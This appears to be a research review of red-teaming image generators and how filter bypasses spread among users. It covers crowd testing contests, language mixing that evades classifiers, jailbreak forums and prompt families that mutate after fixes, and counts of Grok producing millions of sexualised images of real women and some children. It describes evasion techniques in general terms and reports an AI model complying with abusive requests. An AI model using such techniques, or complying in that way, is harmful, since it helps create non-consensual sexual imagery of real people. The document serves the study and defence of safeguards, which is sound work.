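Coded language got past nearly every text check but gave users almost no advantage once a classifier checked the image. Image classifiers have more trouble with visual similarity, where the user requests a harmless substitute that looks like the prohibited content. This is presumably because the image does contain the harmless substitute, and someone has to decide whether it still breaks the rule.

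The 86% figure also combines very different rates for different types of harm. The image classifiers caught over 99% of the unsafe pictures that raters had marked as sexual, but only 59% of those marked as violent. The rates were 24% for bias and 30% for hate, though these are based on only 21 and 12 pairs respectively. Image classifiers work best when the violation is plainly visible in a single image, as it was in over half of the submissions.

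The comparison is somewhat unfair to the text classifiers. The raters judged each prompt right after judging the picture it produced, with the picture still in front of them, so they had information the classifiers lacked. The sample was also harder to classify than normal traffic, because volunteers could only submit prompts that had already produced a picture and earned points for prompts that looked innocent. The classifiers would probably have done much better on blunt requests.

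Like the figures from OpenAI's own test, these percentages do not measure how often ordinary requests produce forbidden pictures. The volunteers also submitted only what they considered failures. The roughly 1,240 different prompts they submitted are about 10% of the 12,087 they tried, but this share is not a failure rate either, because some of the other prompts may have produced harmful pictures that nobody reported, and the single enthusiast dominates the total. Estimating the rate for ordinary use would require a random sample of ordinary requests, which only the provider has.

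For 44% of the unsafe pictures, people had read the prompts and found them harmless. This is the reason to check the picture itself, and it still applies even though language models have improved text checks since 2023.

### Taking the test to Africa and India

Anyone could enter the first round, but nobody in Africa tried a prompt. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes how the organisers then recruited participants there. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they spoke at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, held webinars and office hours, and ran an event in Lagos. In the round that followed, 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and the round added about 3,000 examples.

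Testers in California would have had trouble finding some of these problems. A prompt in Pidgin English produced a seemingly harmless picture of a cat's eye, which some participants thought could frighten children because people in the region associate cats with witchcraft. Only 127 of the 3,716 prompts (about 3%) used an African language, so recruiting people from the region drew on their knowledge of local life much more than it tested the filters on local languages.

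For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) instead recruited students through contracts with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, avoiding the biggest cities. The students attended workshops on AI safety and then tested image models for up to 12 weeks, while their teachers checked the submissions and gave feedback. They produced 26,139 pairs, about 17 times as many as in the first round of Adversarial Nibbler. Only 83 of the prompts had appeared in the earlier collection.

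Many students wrote as they talk, mixing English with a local language. The researchers ran these mixed prompts and their English translations through two text classifiers, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the translations, but it did not flag 39% of those prompts in their original form. Perspective API did not flag the originals of 25% of the translations it flagged. The researchers conclude that mixing languages can get a prompt past a filter.

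But the classifiers also made the opposite error, flagging some mixed-language prompts while passing their translations. Overall, ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations, while Perspective API flagged 20.6% and 20.9%. Mixing languages therefore mainly made the classifiers less consistent, and only slightly more lenient. This inconsistency still helps someone willing to try several versions of a prompt, and it may cause honest bilingual users' requests to fail because of a single word.

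The students also reported harms that the form did not list. Models drew people wearing sandals in a temple, replaced regional dishes with burgers, and gave a Hindu goddess a guitar instead of her traditional instrument. Few of these pictures would break a provider's published rules. This is evidence that the rules leave out things many users find offensive, which a better classifier will not fix.

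### Auditing without a contest

People also find failures when nobody has organised a test. Shen, DeVos and colleagues named this practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), which examines cases where users noticed a problem with a product and investigated it together. In the best-known case, a Twitter user saw that the site's automatic cropping had kept his face in a preview and cut out his Black colleague's. Others tested the cropping with their own pictures, and some found counter-examples. Twitter had checked the software for bias before introducing it, but its staff had not foreseen how people would use it.

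Shen and colleagues give several reasons why in-house tests miss such problems. Staff may lack the background to recognise a harm or know where to look for it. Some harms appear only in a particular setting, and the ways people use a product change after its release. One company's team spent months on race and gender bias in image-captioning software, then learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

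Unlike these users, abusers with a working bypass do not want the company to know about it, so everyday auditing will probably find stereotypes and unwanted pictures more readily than deliberate bypasses. Contests fill part of that gap by rewarding people for disclosing what works and letting them attempt things that providers' terms usually forbid.

Deng and colleagues built their tool to make everyday auditing more organised, with worked examples, a report form and a forum. Students who looked at more examples found more to report, but they also tended to submit close variations on what they had seen. The tool highlighted neglected topics, yet 69% of the tags for affected groups were race or gender. Public testers will think of a wide range of problems only if they differ from one another and don't all start from the same examples.

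The reports then went to 84 paid checkers. On average, 80% of them understood why the reporter considered a result harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood the harm but most checkers did not, possibly because few of them belonged to the affected group. One of the ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results worried that a majority vote would further silence minorities. A provider that discards every report in which its raters don't recognise the harm will miss some of the problems it needed outsiders to find.

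### What a crowd costs

Even when volunteers are unpaid, checking their submissions takes paid work. In Adversarial Nibbler, five professional raters each spent just over five minutes on a submission, so checking all 1,518 took more than 630 hours. The project in Africa and India paid participants and supervisors an average of $120 to $150 each, or roughly $4 or $5 per pair if every university had filled all of its places.

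Testing can be a burden on the testers. In Punjab, the only site where the researchers budgeted for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service. Nobody knows how many would have done so elsewhere. Testers also put unpaid effort into each find. The students in Deng and colleagues' study explored five sets of prompts for every report they filed. A practitioner in that study thought it unfair to pay only for reports, but feared that people would pretend to explore if the company paid for their time.

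Crowds submit many repeats. Four rounds of Adversarial Nibbler collected 6,105 prompts, of which 3,748 were distinct. Some of the repeats are legitimate, because volunteers could submit several pictures for one prompt, but someone still has to sort them. The organisers offered a generous bonus for avoiding near-copies, which suggests that they expected this problem.

Rastogi and colleagues compared the prompts from Africa and India with the earlier collection and found a large block of earlier prompts that resembled nothing in the new data. Most of that block came from one submitter. Such prolific volunteers are valuable testers because they persist as a determined abuser would. They are a problem when a provider uses the collection as a benchmark, because a model can then score well by resisting one person's style.

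In-house testers avoid several of these problems. They know the rules, can see which filter failed, and can work on a model before its release, but they lack the range of languages, settings and odd ideas that thousands of users bring. It makes sense to use staff and automated tests for the failures a provider already knows about, and to pay outside testers to find new ones.

### Extending human finds by machine

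Language models can do some of the work of writing test prompts. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, chose 1,000 prompts from the contest, 250 for each of four kinds of harm. They told four language models to vary each prompt using one of seven strategies, such as vagueness or a change of place, drawn from the volunteers' explanations. Software then picked the versions that were least alike, up to 28 for each original. The process produced 27,650 new prompts in about 12 hours, whereas collecting the originals had taken months.

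It is hard to tell whether the machine-written prompts work as well as the human ones. Of three automatic classifiers, the first flagged 41% of the pictures from the human prompts and 31% of those from the machine-written prompts. The second went from 18% to 12%, but the third rose from 15% to 36%. The comparison is uneven because volunteers had already selected the human-prompted pictures as harmful, while the machine-prompted set included whatever each model produced. No person checked the new pictures. The nudity classifier flagged 31% of the pictures from prompts about bias, nearly as many as the 36% from prompts about sex, so it may often have been reacting to something other than the intended harm. The researchers also reused the old generators to keep the results comparable with the contest's.

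The measured gain in variety is clearer. The human prompts named 58 places and the new ones 535. Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the mentions are spread, rose from 5.28 to 7.48 bits, equivalent to an increase from about 39 equally common places to about 179. Part of this gain came from the method itself, since one of the seven strategies was to swap in other places and the new set was nearly 28 times as large. The researchers acknowledge that language models may fall back on stereotypes about places they know poorly. A model can easily add Lagos to a prompt, but the concern about the cat's eye came from people who knew what it would mean there.

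Machine expansion looks most useful after a person has found a bypass. Once a provider has repaired it, the provider can generate a few dozen variations and see how many still work. If most do, the fix stops only the known wording and its close copies.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, tested a closer partnership between people and AI, though on shopping chatbots rather than image generators. They asked 71 people to make a chatbot fail, with and without AI agents that suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report. With the agents' help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But the suggestions could also narrow what people tried next. People often accepted the agents' verdicts and drafts with little change, and a provider gets little human judgement from testers who simply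 approve what an agent proposes.

Park and colleagues also asked four practitioners what they would need before acting on such reports. The practitioners wanted to know which areas the testers had covered and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. A single retest is unreliable with image generators because their output is partly random. A prompt that yields a forbidden picture one time in ten will pass one retest nine times in ten without any repair. A tester would need 29 clean results in a row to bring the chance of missing an unrepaired fault below 5%.

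## How bypasses spread from user to user

Contest volunteers report the bypasses they find to the organisers. Outside contests, people who get past a filter tell other users how they did it on public forums such as Reddit, in Discord and Telegram groups, and on websites that collect prompts. Many people learn ordinary image prompting the same way. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes online communities where beginners learn from enthusiasts who post their prompts.

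### The forum that Reddit closed

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a Reddit forum for getting past the restrictions of ChatGPT and, later, other chatbots. It gained 12,800 members in its first six months, according to Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, a study of bypasses for text chatbots. By December 2025, it had more than 229,000, as the technology news site PiunikaWeb reported.

Most of those members probably never shared a bypass. The forum had about 13,500 members when Shen, Chen and colleagues collected its 225 prompts in 2023, and 183 accounts (a little over 1%) had posted all of them.

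The early prompts were for text, but by late 2025 some users were trading advice on pictures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a WIRED investigation. In one Reddit thread, users exchanged prompts to make Google's Gemini change the clothing in photographs of women. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a revealing edit, and another replied with the fabricated picture. The Shopifreaks newsletter item *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025) names r/ChatGPTJailbreak as one of the forums involved.

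WIRED also ran a few tests and found that basic English prompts could produce such edits. The user with the photograph found a stranger on the forum who was willing to make the picture, but may not have needed any secret wording to make it themselves.

Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak on or just before 18 December 2025. PiunikaWeb reported that members had no warning. The notice that replaced the forum cited only Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy, which tells users not to "break the site" or interfere with its normal use. It did not explain how the forum had broken that rule.

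WIRED's report appeared within days. The magazine had alerted Reddit to the request and the fabricated picture, and Reddit's safety team removed both. A spokesperson said Reddit prohibits intimate media made without consent and had banned the forum under its site rules. The ban notice cited a different rule, although the spokesperson's statement seems to imply that sexual deepfakes were the reason. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether WIRED's enquiry prompted the ban.

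### Copying, varying and starting again

The fullest record of how bypasses change as people copy them dates from 2023 and covers text chatbots. Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 of them as attempts to get past a chatbot's restrictions. They compared the text of every pair of these attempts and grouped similar ones into 131 families.

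About nine in ten families stayed small. On average, a small family lasted 42 days and reached two places through two accounts, while the 11 largest lasted 208 days and reached seven places through 24 accounts. The researchers suggest that people pass on a wording and write variants of it once it has proved to work, whereas a wording that doesn't catch on soon disappears.

The earliest large family of bypass prompts began on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord a month later. Prompts tended to reach prompt websites last, on average 23 days after Reddit or Discord. The family stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI kept blocking new versions.

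When providers blocked a bypass, users rewrote their prompts. The prompts they shared were longest in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released models with stronger safeguards. After the November release, 71% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. OpenAI seems to have made a narrow fix, which blocks known wordings but not the whole class of request.

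Of the 803 accounts that shared a bypass, 632 did so only once. Most of the variety came from this large group of occasional contributors, and a few persistent users kept bypasses up to date. Twenty-eight accounts revised theirs for more than 100 days. The most prolific, on Discord, posted 36 prompts in 250 days and adapted them to newer models from OpenAI and Google.

A bypass for one provider's product can also work on another's. The most effective prompts written for ChatGPT worked more than 90% of the time on models from four other developers. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that a prompt that had produced forbidden images in ChatGPT also produced them in Grok. After one provider fixes its product, the prompt keeps circulating and may still work on a competitor's.

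### What a forum adds

A lone user whose wording fails can't easily tell whether the provider has fixed the gap or the attempt was unlucky. Ruling out bad luck can take dozens of tries, but a few dozen forum members can do it in one evening by trying once each.

Fortune (2023) described a website where visitors could add bypasses for chatbots, try other people's, and vote them up or down by how well they worked. Its founder also had a newsletter with several thousand followers, so people who submitted good bypasses could gain some fame. News of a workaround can also spread fast without such a site. Tech Brew (2026) reported that when X limited Grok's image tools to paying users in January 2026, people found workarounds within hours, although these bypassed a paywall rather than a filter.

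A forum also keeps a record of what its members have learned. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments from June to November 2025 in a long-running series of threads about sexual deepfakes on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. Each time a thread filled up and a new one began, someone posted the same links to written guides, so newcomers could start with what earlier members had worked out.

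Most of this teaching concerned models that people download and run on their own computers, without a provider's filter. Grok accounted for about 13% of the mentions of particular models, but mentioning it doesn't mean that someone got past its filter. The study is therefore better evidence of how people teach one another than of how often they bypass a provider's rules.

Members who taught others wrote only 1.3% of the comments, but two thirds of the posts that shared a tool or guide received a reply, compared with 42% of the requests for a picture. Members also recommended particular experts by name.

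Asking for a picture rarely worked. In an automated count, only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%) received one. The true share is probably higher, because the software missed many replies, but so few requests were met that people had a reason to learn to make pictures themselves. Of the 172 named users who posted pictures, 71 had begun by only talking or asking, and 40 of those had exchanged posts with a teacher before posting their first picture. This fits the idea that teaching turns onlookers into makers but doesn't prove it, because there is no comparable figure for onlookers who never made anything.

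Another part of 4chan consists mainly of requests. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* examined 1,000 opening posts from the site's adult request board and classed 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of the people depicted seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Some users supplied the requested pictures, so a person could be depicted in a sexual deepfake even if the requester lacked the skill to make one.

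### When the product spreads the prompt

Generators increasingly have built-in ways for users to share prompts. A remix button lets a user alter another person's picture or clip, and a public gallery shows strangers what others have made. A template supplies most of a request, and the user fills in the details. OpenAI added an Images area to ChatGPT in December 2025. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) said the area was meant "to spark inspiration". OpenAI added templates and shared prompts with Images 2.5 in September 2026, and its announcement invited readers to try a prompt "currently going viral" that shows people as they might have looked in the 1980s.

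The same feature can spread a bypass, and people who receive it can use it without knowing what it is. Suppose someone shares the prompt for a 1925 circus portrait, which sometimes produces a forbidden clown. Thousands of people may try it with family photographs, and some will get the clown without intending to.

When users share prompts inside the product, the provider can also see what is spreading. Suppose the check on finished pictures normally blocks one in 1,000, but blocks 60 in 1,000 of those made with the circus prompt. The provider can notice this before anyone complains, trace the pictures to one shared prompt and switch off its link. People can still copy the words by hand, but they lose the easiest way to pass the prompt on. If the prompt were shared on Discord, the provider would have to be a member of the right server to learn that it existed.

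Share links can also spread the results elsewhere. WIRED, quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok*, found explicit sexual videos through links from Grok's video tool. Google had indexed some of the links, and users had posted others on a deepfake forum. Grok's app did not publish the videos by default, but anyone with a link could open them.

### Boasts and private groups

A post that says a wording works may be mistaken, outdated or exaggerated. Shen, Chen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 large families on the model then behind ChatGPT, and 37 worked more than 80% of the time. But these families had spread widely, so the average forum claim is presumably less reliable. A few prompts were so badly designed that ChatGPT refused questions it would have answered without them.

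Researchers can't readily repeat this check for sexual pictures of real people. Medeiros and colleagues chose for ethical reasons not to view or store any images, so they couldn't confirm that members had made what they claimed. Counting posts has a similar weakness, because many people may repeat a claim that none of them has tested.

Forum evidence also leaves out what members deliberately hide. In 2023, one family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and its users had asked one another to keep it off public sites to avoid detection. In January 2026, a Telegram user similarly complained that too many people were using Grok openly under women's posts on X, and wrote that it "should be done in private groups". The newsletter Indicator reprinted the remark from the news site 404 Media, whose reporter Emanuel Maiberg had by then followed one such Telegram group for about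 two years. He judged from the workarounds posted there that some companies prevented abuse better than others. Following one group for that long is valuable, but nobody knows how typical the group is.

Established members are the most likely to move out of public view. On 4chan, they wrote 8% of the comments but a third of the comments that mentioned one encrypted messaging app, where some said they shared more extreme pictures.

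When these users keep a bypass secret, it reaches few people and gets little testing, but the provider may not hear of it for months. Public posting brings more users and more testing, though the provider may learn of the bypass sooner. The exchange about the woman in the sari was on an open forum, where a journalist could find it. Within weeks, eight senators cited it in the U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026), which asked six companies, including Google's parent, how they prevented such edits.

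### Whether closing a forum works

In an earlier case, Reddit shut r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018, after updating its rule on involuntary pornography the same day. The forum had nearly 90,000 subscribers and specialised in fake celebrity pornography made with AI. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that members were already regrouping on Discord and on websites of their own. One of those websites, MrDeepfakes, opened about a week after the ban. Many former members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

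MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May 2025, after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* treats the two as a single event and measures what happened on three other sites, only one of which it names.

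For each site, the researchers combined sections on other kinds of pornography, weighting them so that the mixture matched the deepfake section's activity before the events. They used this mixture to estimate what would have happened without the events. The table gives the average weekly difference between each deepfake section's activity and its estimate, from 28 April to the end of September.

| Section | What was counted | Difference per week |
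|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 |

To test whether such gaps could arise by chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for sections that had no reason to change. The gaps in the first five rows stood out from all of those comparisons, but the gaps in the last two did not.

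This is good evidence that the law and the closure together did not discourage people on these sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' members moved to them, because the study did not track individual users. Website A's rise also began in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April.

The increases also look too large to be mainly displacement from MrDeepfakes. That site accumulated about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737. Unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier towards the end, most of the extra posts must have had another cause, such as better tools or a growing audience.

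Model files are easier to trace from site to site than the people who use them. In May 2025, Civitai, a site where users share image models, banned models made to depict real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites investigations reporting that about 5,000 of these models moved to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in 4chan posts about models and tools that July and August, and suggest that Civitai's ban caused it. But their data begin in June, so they can't compare the rise with posting levels before the ban.

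Taking away a reward may also slow the spread. Medeiros and colleagues tracked Reddit posts about commercial apps that fabricate nude pictures, some of which gave users free credits for recruiting others. In October 2025, the app mentioned most often reserved the right to end its rewards and remove users' credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users, however, switched to rival apps.

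For r/ChatGPTJailbreak itself, there is only an early report. PiunikaWeb wrote that displaced members were filling Discord servers, but gave no numbers.

The deepfake sites are an imperfect guide to the effects of such a move, because their members trade pictures and downloadable models, which still work afterward. A bypass wording stops working when the provider fixes the gap, so a bypass forum needs a steady supply of new finds and many people to test them. Scattering its members across smaller servers should slow both discovery and testing, and casual visitors will no longer come across working prompts. But the provider can't read those servers as easily as it could read Reddit, so a bypass that survives the move may go unrepaired for longer.

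## Outside counts of what Grok let through

Outsiders could count the pictures Grok made, whereas people who study forums mostly see claims about pictures. Grok has an account on X, a social network that, like xAI, is one of Elon Musk's companies. When a user replied to someone's photograph and asked for a change, the account posted the result publicly. Most generators deliver their pictures privately, which helps explain why outsiders have measured Grok more than any other generator in use.

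### Much of it needed no bypass

In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine.

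Most of these users did not have to bypass a filter. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, stresses that they "did not need to circumvent the system" because simple, direct requests worked. Virginia, which sued over Grok in November 2026, alleges that xAI's published instructions to the model set few limits on sexual content and told it to "assume good intent" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*).

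If a plain request works, the filter is missing or too lenient to matter, and a provider that responds by collecting clever wordings is working on the wrong problem. Some of the pictures may not have broken X's rules at the time. X said it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity and child sexual exploitation, but it didn't say until mid-January that Grok's account would refuse to show real people in bikinis.

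Veiled descriptions became more important after xAI restricted Grok, because users then had restrictions to get around. However, nearly all the large counts cover the weeks before the restrictions.

### Four counts of the same flood

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Conger and colleagues reported it alongside a separate count by the Times. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, had already analysed a slightly earlier set of images for AI Forensics. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) covered a one-day count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh.

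| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or about 3 million |
| The Times (Conger and colleagues) | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
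| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Oh (Bloomberg) | 24 hours in early January | Images posted by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in the period. Because the random sample was so large, sampling error could shift the estimated total by only about 30,000 images either way.

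The estimate for children rests on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show a child, or about one in 200, and scaled this up to 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for the added uncertainty of judging age from a fabricated picture.

Bouchaud's figures suggest that the result depends heavily on dates and definitions. An AI model judged that 2% of those 20,000 images, or about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud then reviewed them by hand and found 30 showing young women or girls in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would contain about 7,000. But the AI Forensics collection includes only the first two days of the surge, and CCDH also counted sexual poses, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one.

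CCDH's broad definition of a sexualised image is the main weakness of its headline number. The definition includes swimwear, and CCDH did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. A picture that a woman requested of herself on a beach would count, as would a picture of an invented person. The 3 million figure therefore estimates the number of sexualised images, and the number of people abused could be very different.

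Consent was probably uncommon, judging by Bouchaud's data on requests. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone who had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions were requests for an image. This pattern fits strangers altering other people's pictures much better than users altering their own, although many of the other mentions were ordinary questions, and the person who posts a photograph isn't always the person in it.

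The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. It left out men and called its estimate conservative, so its 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million can both be right. The two estimates average about 200,000 and 273,000 images a day, and Oh's hourly rate comes to about 161,000 a day. The three counts used different definitions and methods but differ by less than a factor of two, which is good evidence of the scale.

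The AI Forensics sample is a weaker basis for estimating a total. Bouchaud did not claim to have collected everything and said the findings applied only to the data collected. The manual check of the software's labels covered 100 images, enough to confirm a share near 53% only to within about ten percentage points. Retellings have also inflated the finding. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes the 53% as "explicit imagery", although it includes images of people in bikinis, which most people would not call explicit.

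### The requests nobody counted

None of these counts shows how often Grok refused. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 pictures from a generator that forbids clowns, and finds that 100 of them show clowns. The researcher would see the same pictures whether users asked for 100 clowns and the filter stopped none, or asked for 10,000 and it stopped 99%.

Because requests on X were public too, an outsider could have filled part of this gap by drawing a random sample of requests for sexualised edits and recording whether Grok's account answered each with a picture, a refusal or nothing. Bouchaud collected requests and images, but as separate sets, and reported no refusal rate. Deleted posts and usage limits would have complicated the exercise, and it would not have covered Grok's app and website, where users make pictures in private.

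Public posting also complicates comparisons with other products. *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of X data from 7 January, notes that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana have been "far less visibly abused at scale" and infers that even basic safeguards can work. That may well be true, but abuse of ChatGPT would be less visible even if it were just as common. The same analysis found that prolific posters produced a substantial share of the abuse on X. Suspending their accounts might have reduced the abuse sooner than a better classifier could, although they could open new ones.

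### What each restriction changed

xAI had early notice. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised pictures of two young girls and described them as a failure in safeguards. A chatbot's apology isn't a statement by the company, but anyone at xAI could have read it. On 3 January, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. That put the responsibility on users and left the generator as it was.

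X first restricted the account on 8 January (9 January in Europe), limiting image generation to paying users. The number of images dropped considerably. Verified users, who mostly pay for that status, made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. A paywall reduces the number of attempts but not the chance that an attempt succeeds. People could also still use Grok's app and website, and X's separate button for editing images.

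On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, in any country and even for paying users. According to Futurism, X and xAI also promised to block users from generating such images where they are illegal, which leaves the same requests available elsewhere.

AI Forensics reported that people in minimal clothing appeared in fewer than 10% of the account's images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the end of December. It concluded that xAI had added some safeguards. This is plausible, but the images date from the days around the announcement, so the safeguards would have had to be working before X described them or just as it did. The paywall had also changed who could request images, and a week of worldwide outrage may have changed what people requested. If requests for such images fell from half of the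 total to a tenth, their share of the output would have fallen as much without a new filter.

The Times found more direct evidence of a filter. A week after the announcement, Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting outfits. The fix looks narrow, though the new rule may have allowed some of those pictures, since it depended on how revealing the clothes were.

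The app and the website were much less affected. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief doesn't explain how it selected the conversations, so they can't be assumed to represent typical use. But they show that far more explicit material came from the app and website than from X. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors, and it reported them to French regulators.

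The company was also slow to remove pictures already on X. CCDH found that almost 30% of the images of children it had identified were still on X a week or more after someone had flagged them, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Some pictures that X had removed were still available at separate web addresses.

By 19 March, xAI had also restricted image generation on the app and website to subscribers. In June, WIRED found sexualised deepfakes made with Grok still in public view, along with guides to getting round its restrictions. This doesn't show how often Grok still produced such pictures, because pictures can stay online after the gap that allowed them has closed, and guides can go out of date. In May, one subscriber had complained to the FTC that requests that used to work now failed, which suggests that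 the restrictions had tightened, but in July a bypass first used on ChatGPT worked on Grok.

xAI gave outsiders little help in sorting this out. It did not respond to the Times, and it sent Reuters an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", as dev.ua reported. Musk wrote in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. His denial doesn't contradict Bouchaud's 30 images, because those showed minimal or transparent clothing and not full nudity.

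### Whether Grok improved between two tests

A controlled test can measure what the counts leave out, because the tester knows every request. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced its restrictions on the account's public output. They asked it to make photographs of clothed people look sexually provocative or humiliating, and often told it that the person had not consented.

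Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the 55 prompts (82%) that reporters gave it in mid-January. In a further round, which Malwarebytes places five days later, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%). In 31 of the 45 earlier cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In 17 cases, they had said the purpose was to degrade the person, according to TechStory. None of the pictures showed full nudity.

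These results show that Grok often complied even when the request made the abuse explicit. They don't measure how often real abusers would succeed, since abusers have no reason to mention that their victim objects. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or nearly the same prompts, so it was possible to build a product that blocked them. But the explicit warnings made these prompts easier to refuse, and a month earlier WIRED had obtained bikini edits from Google's and OpenAI's chatbots with basic prompts.

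The drop from 82% to 67% looks like progress. To check whether chance could explain it, start by assuming that nothing changed between the rounds. The best estimate of Grok's constant success rate is then the combined one:

(45 + 29) / (55 + 43) = 74/98 = 75.5%

The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such rounds would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.755 × 0.245 × (1/55 + 1/43)) ≈ 0.088

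The observed gap is 0.818 − 0.674 = 0.144, which is about 1.6 times the standard error, or typical chance variation (z ≈ 1.6). Researchers usually want a z of at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as real. If Grok had not changed, a gap this large in either direction would still turn up about one time in ten.

That doesn't show that Grok stayed the same either. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32, so the results are consistent with both no improvement and a large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size, Reuters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round.

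Even a larger z would not have explained the drop, because the later prompts may have been harder. One round had 55 prompts and the other had 43, so the sets can't have matched one for one. Prompts by the same reporter were probably also similar to each other, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty. Android Headlines noted that it was unclear whether model updates or randomness caused the drop.

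Both rounds also took place after X's announcement, so neither shows what Grok allowed beforehand. At most, comparing them could reveal a later change that xAI had not announced. The announcement mainly concerned Grok's account on X, and the chatbot itself was still complying.

### Designing a fair before-and-after test

A tester who wants to know whether a fix worked should send the same prompts before and after it. Suppose that of 50 requests for a clown, 41 get through before the fix and 34 after, a fall from 82% to 68%. Treating these as two unrelated samples gives z ≈ 1.6 again. Because the prompts are matched, the tester can also check which ones had a different result after the fix.

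| What happened to individual prompts | Worked before, blocked after | Blocked before, worked after | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes almost all in one direction | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Changes in both directions | 12 | 5 | 14% |

The success rates are identical in the two rows. If the fix did nothing, a prompt whose result changed was equally likely to change in either direction. Seven out of seven changes towards blocking would rarely happen by chance, but 12 out of 17 would not be unusual. This calculation treats the prompts as independent, so seven near-copies of one prompt would be much weaker evidence than seven distinct prompts.

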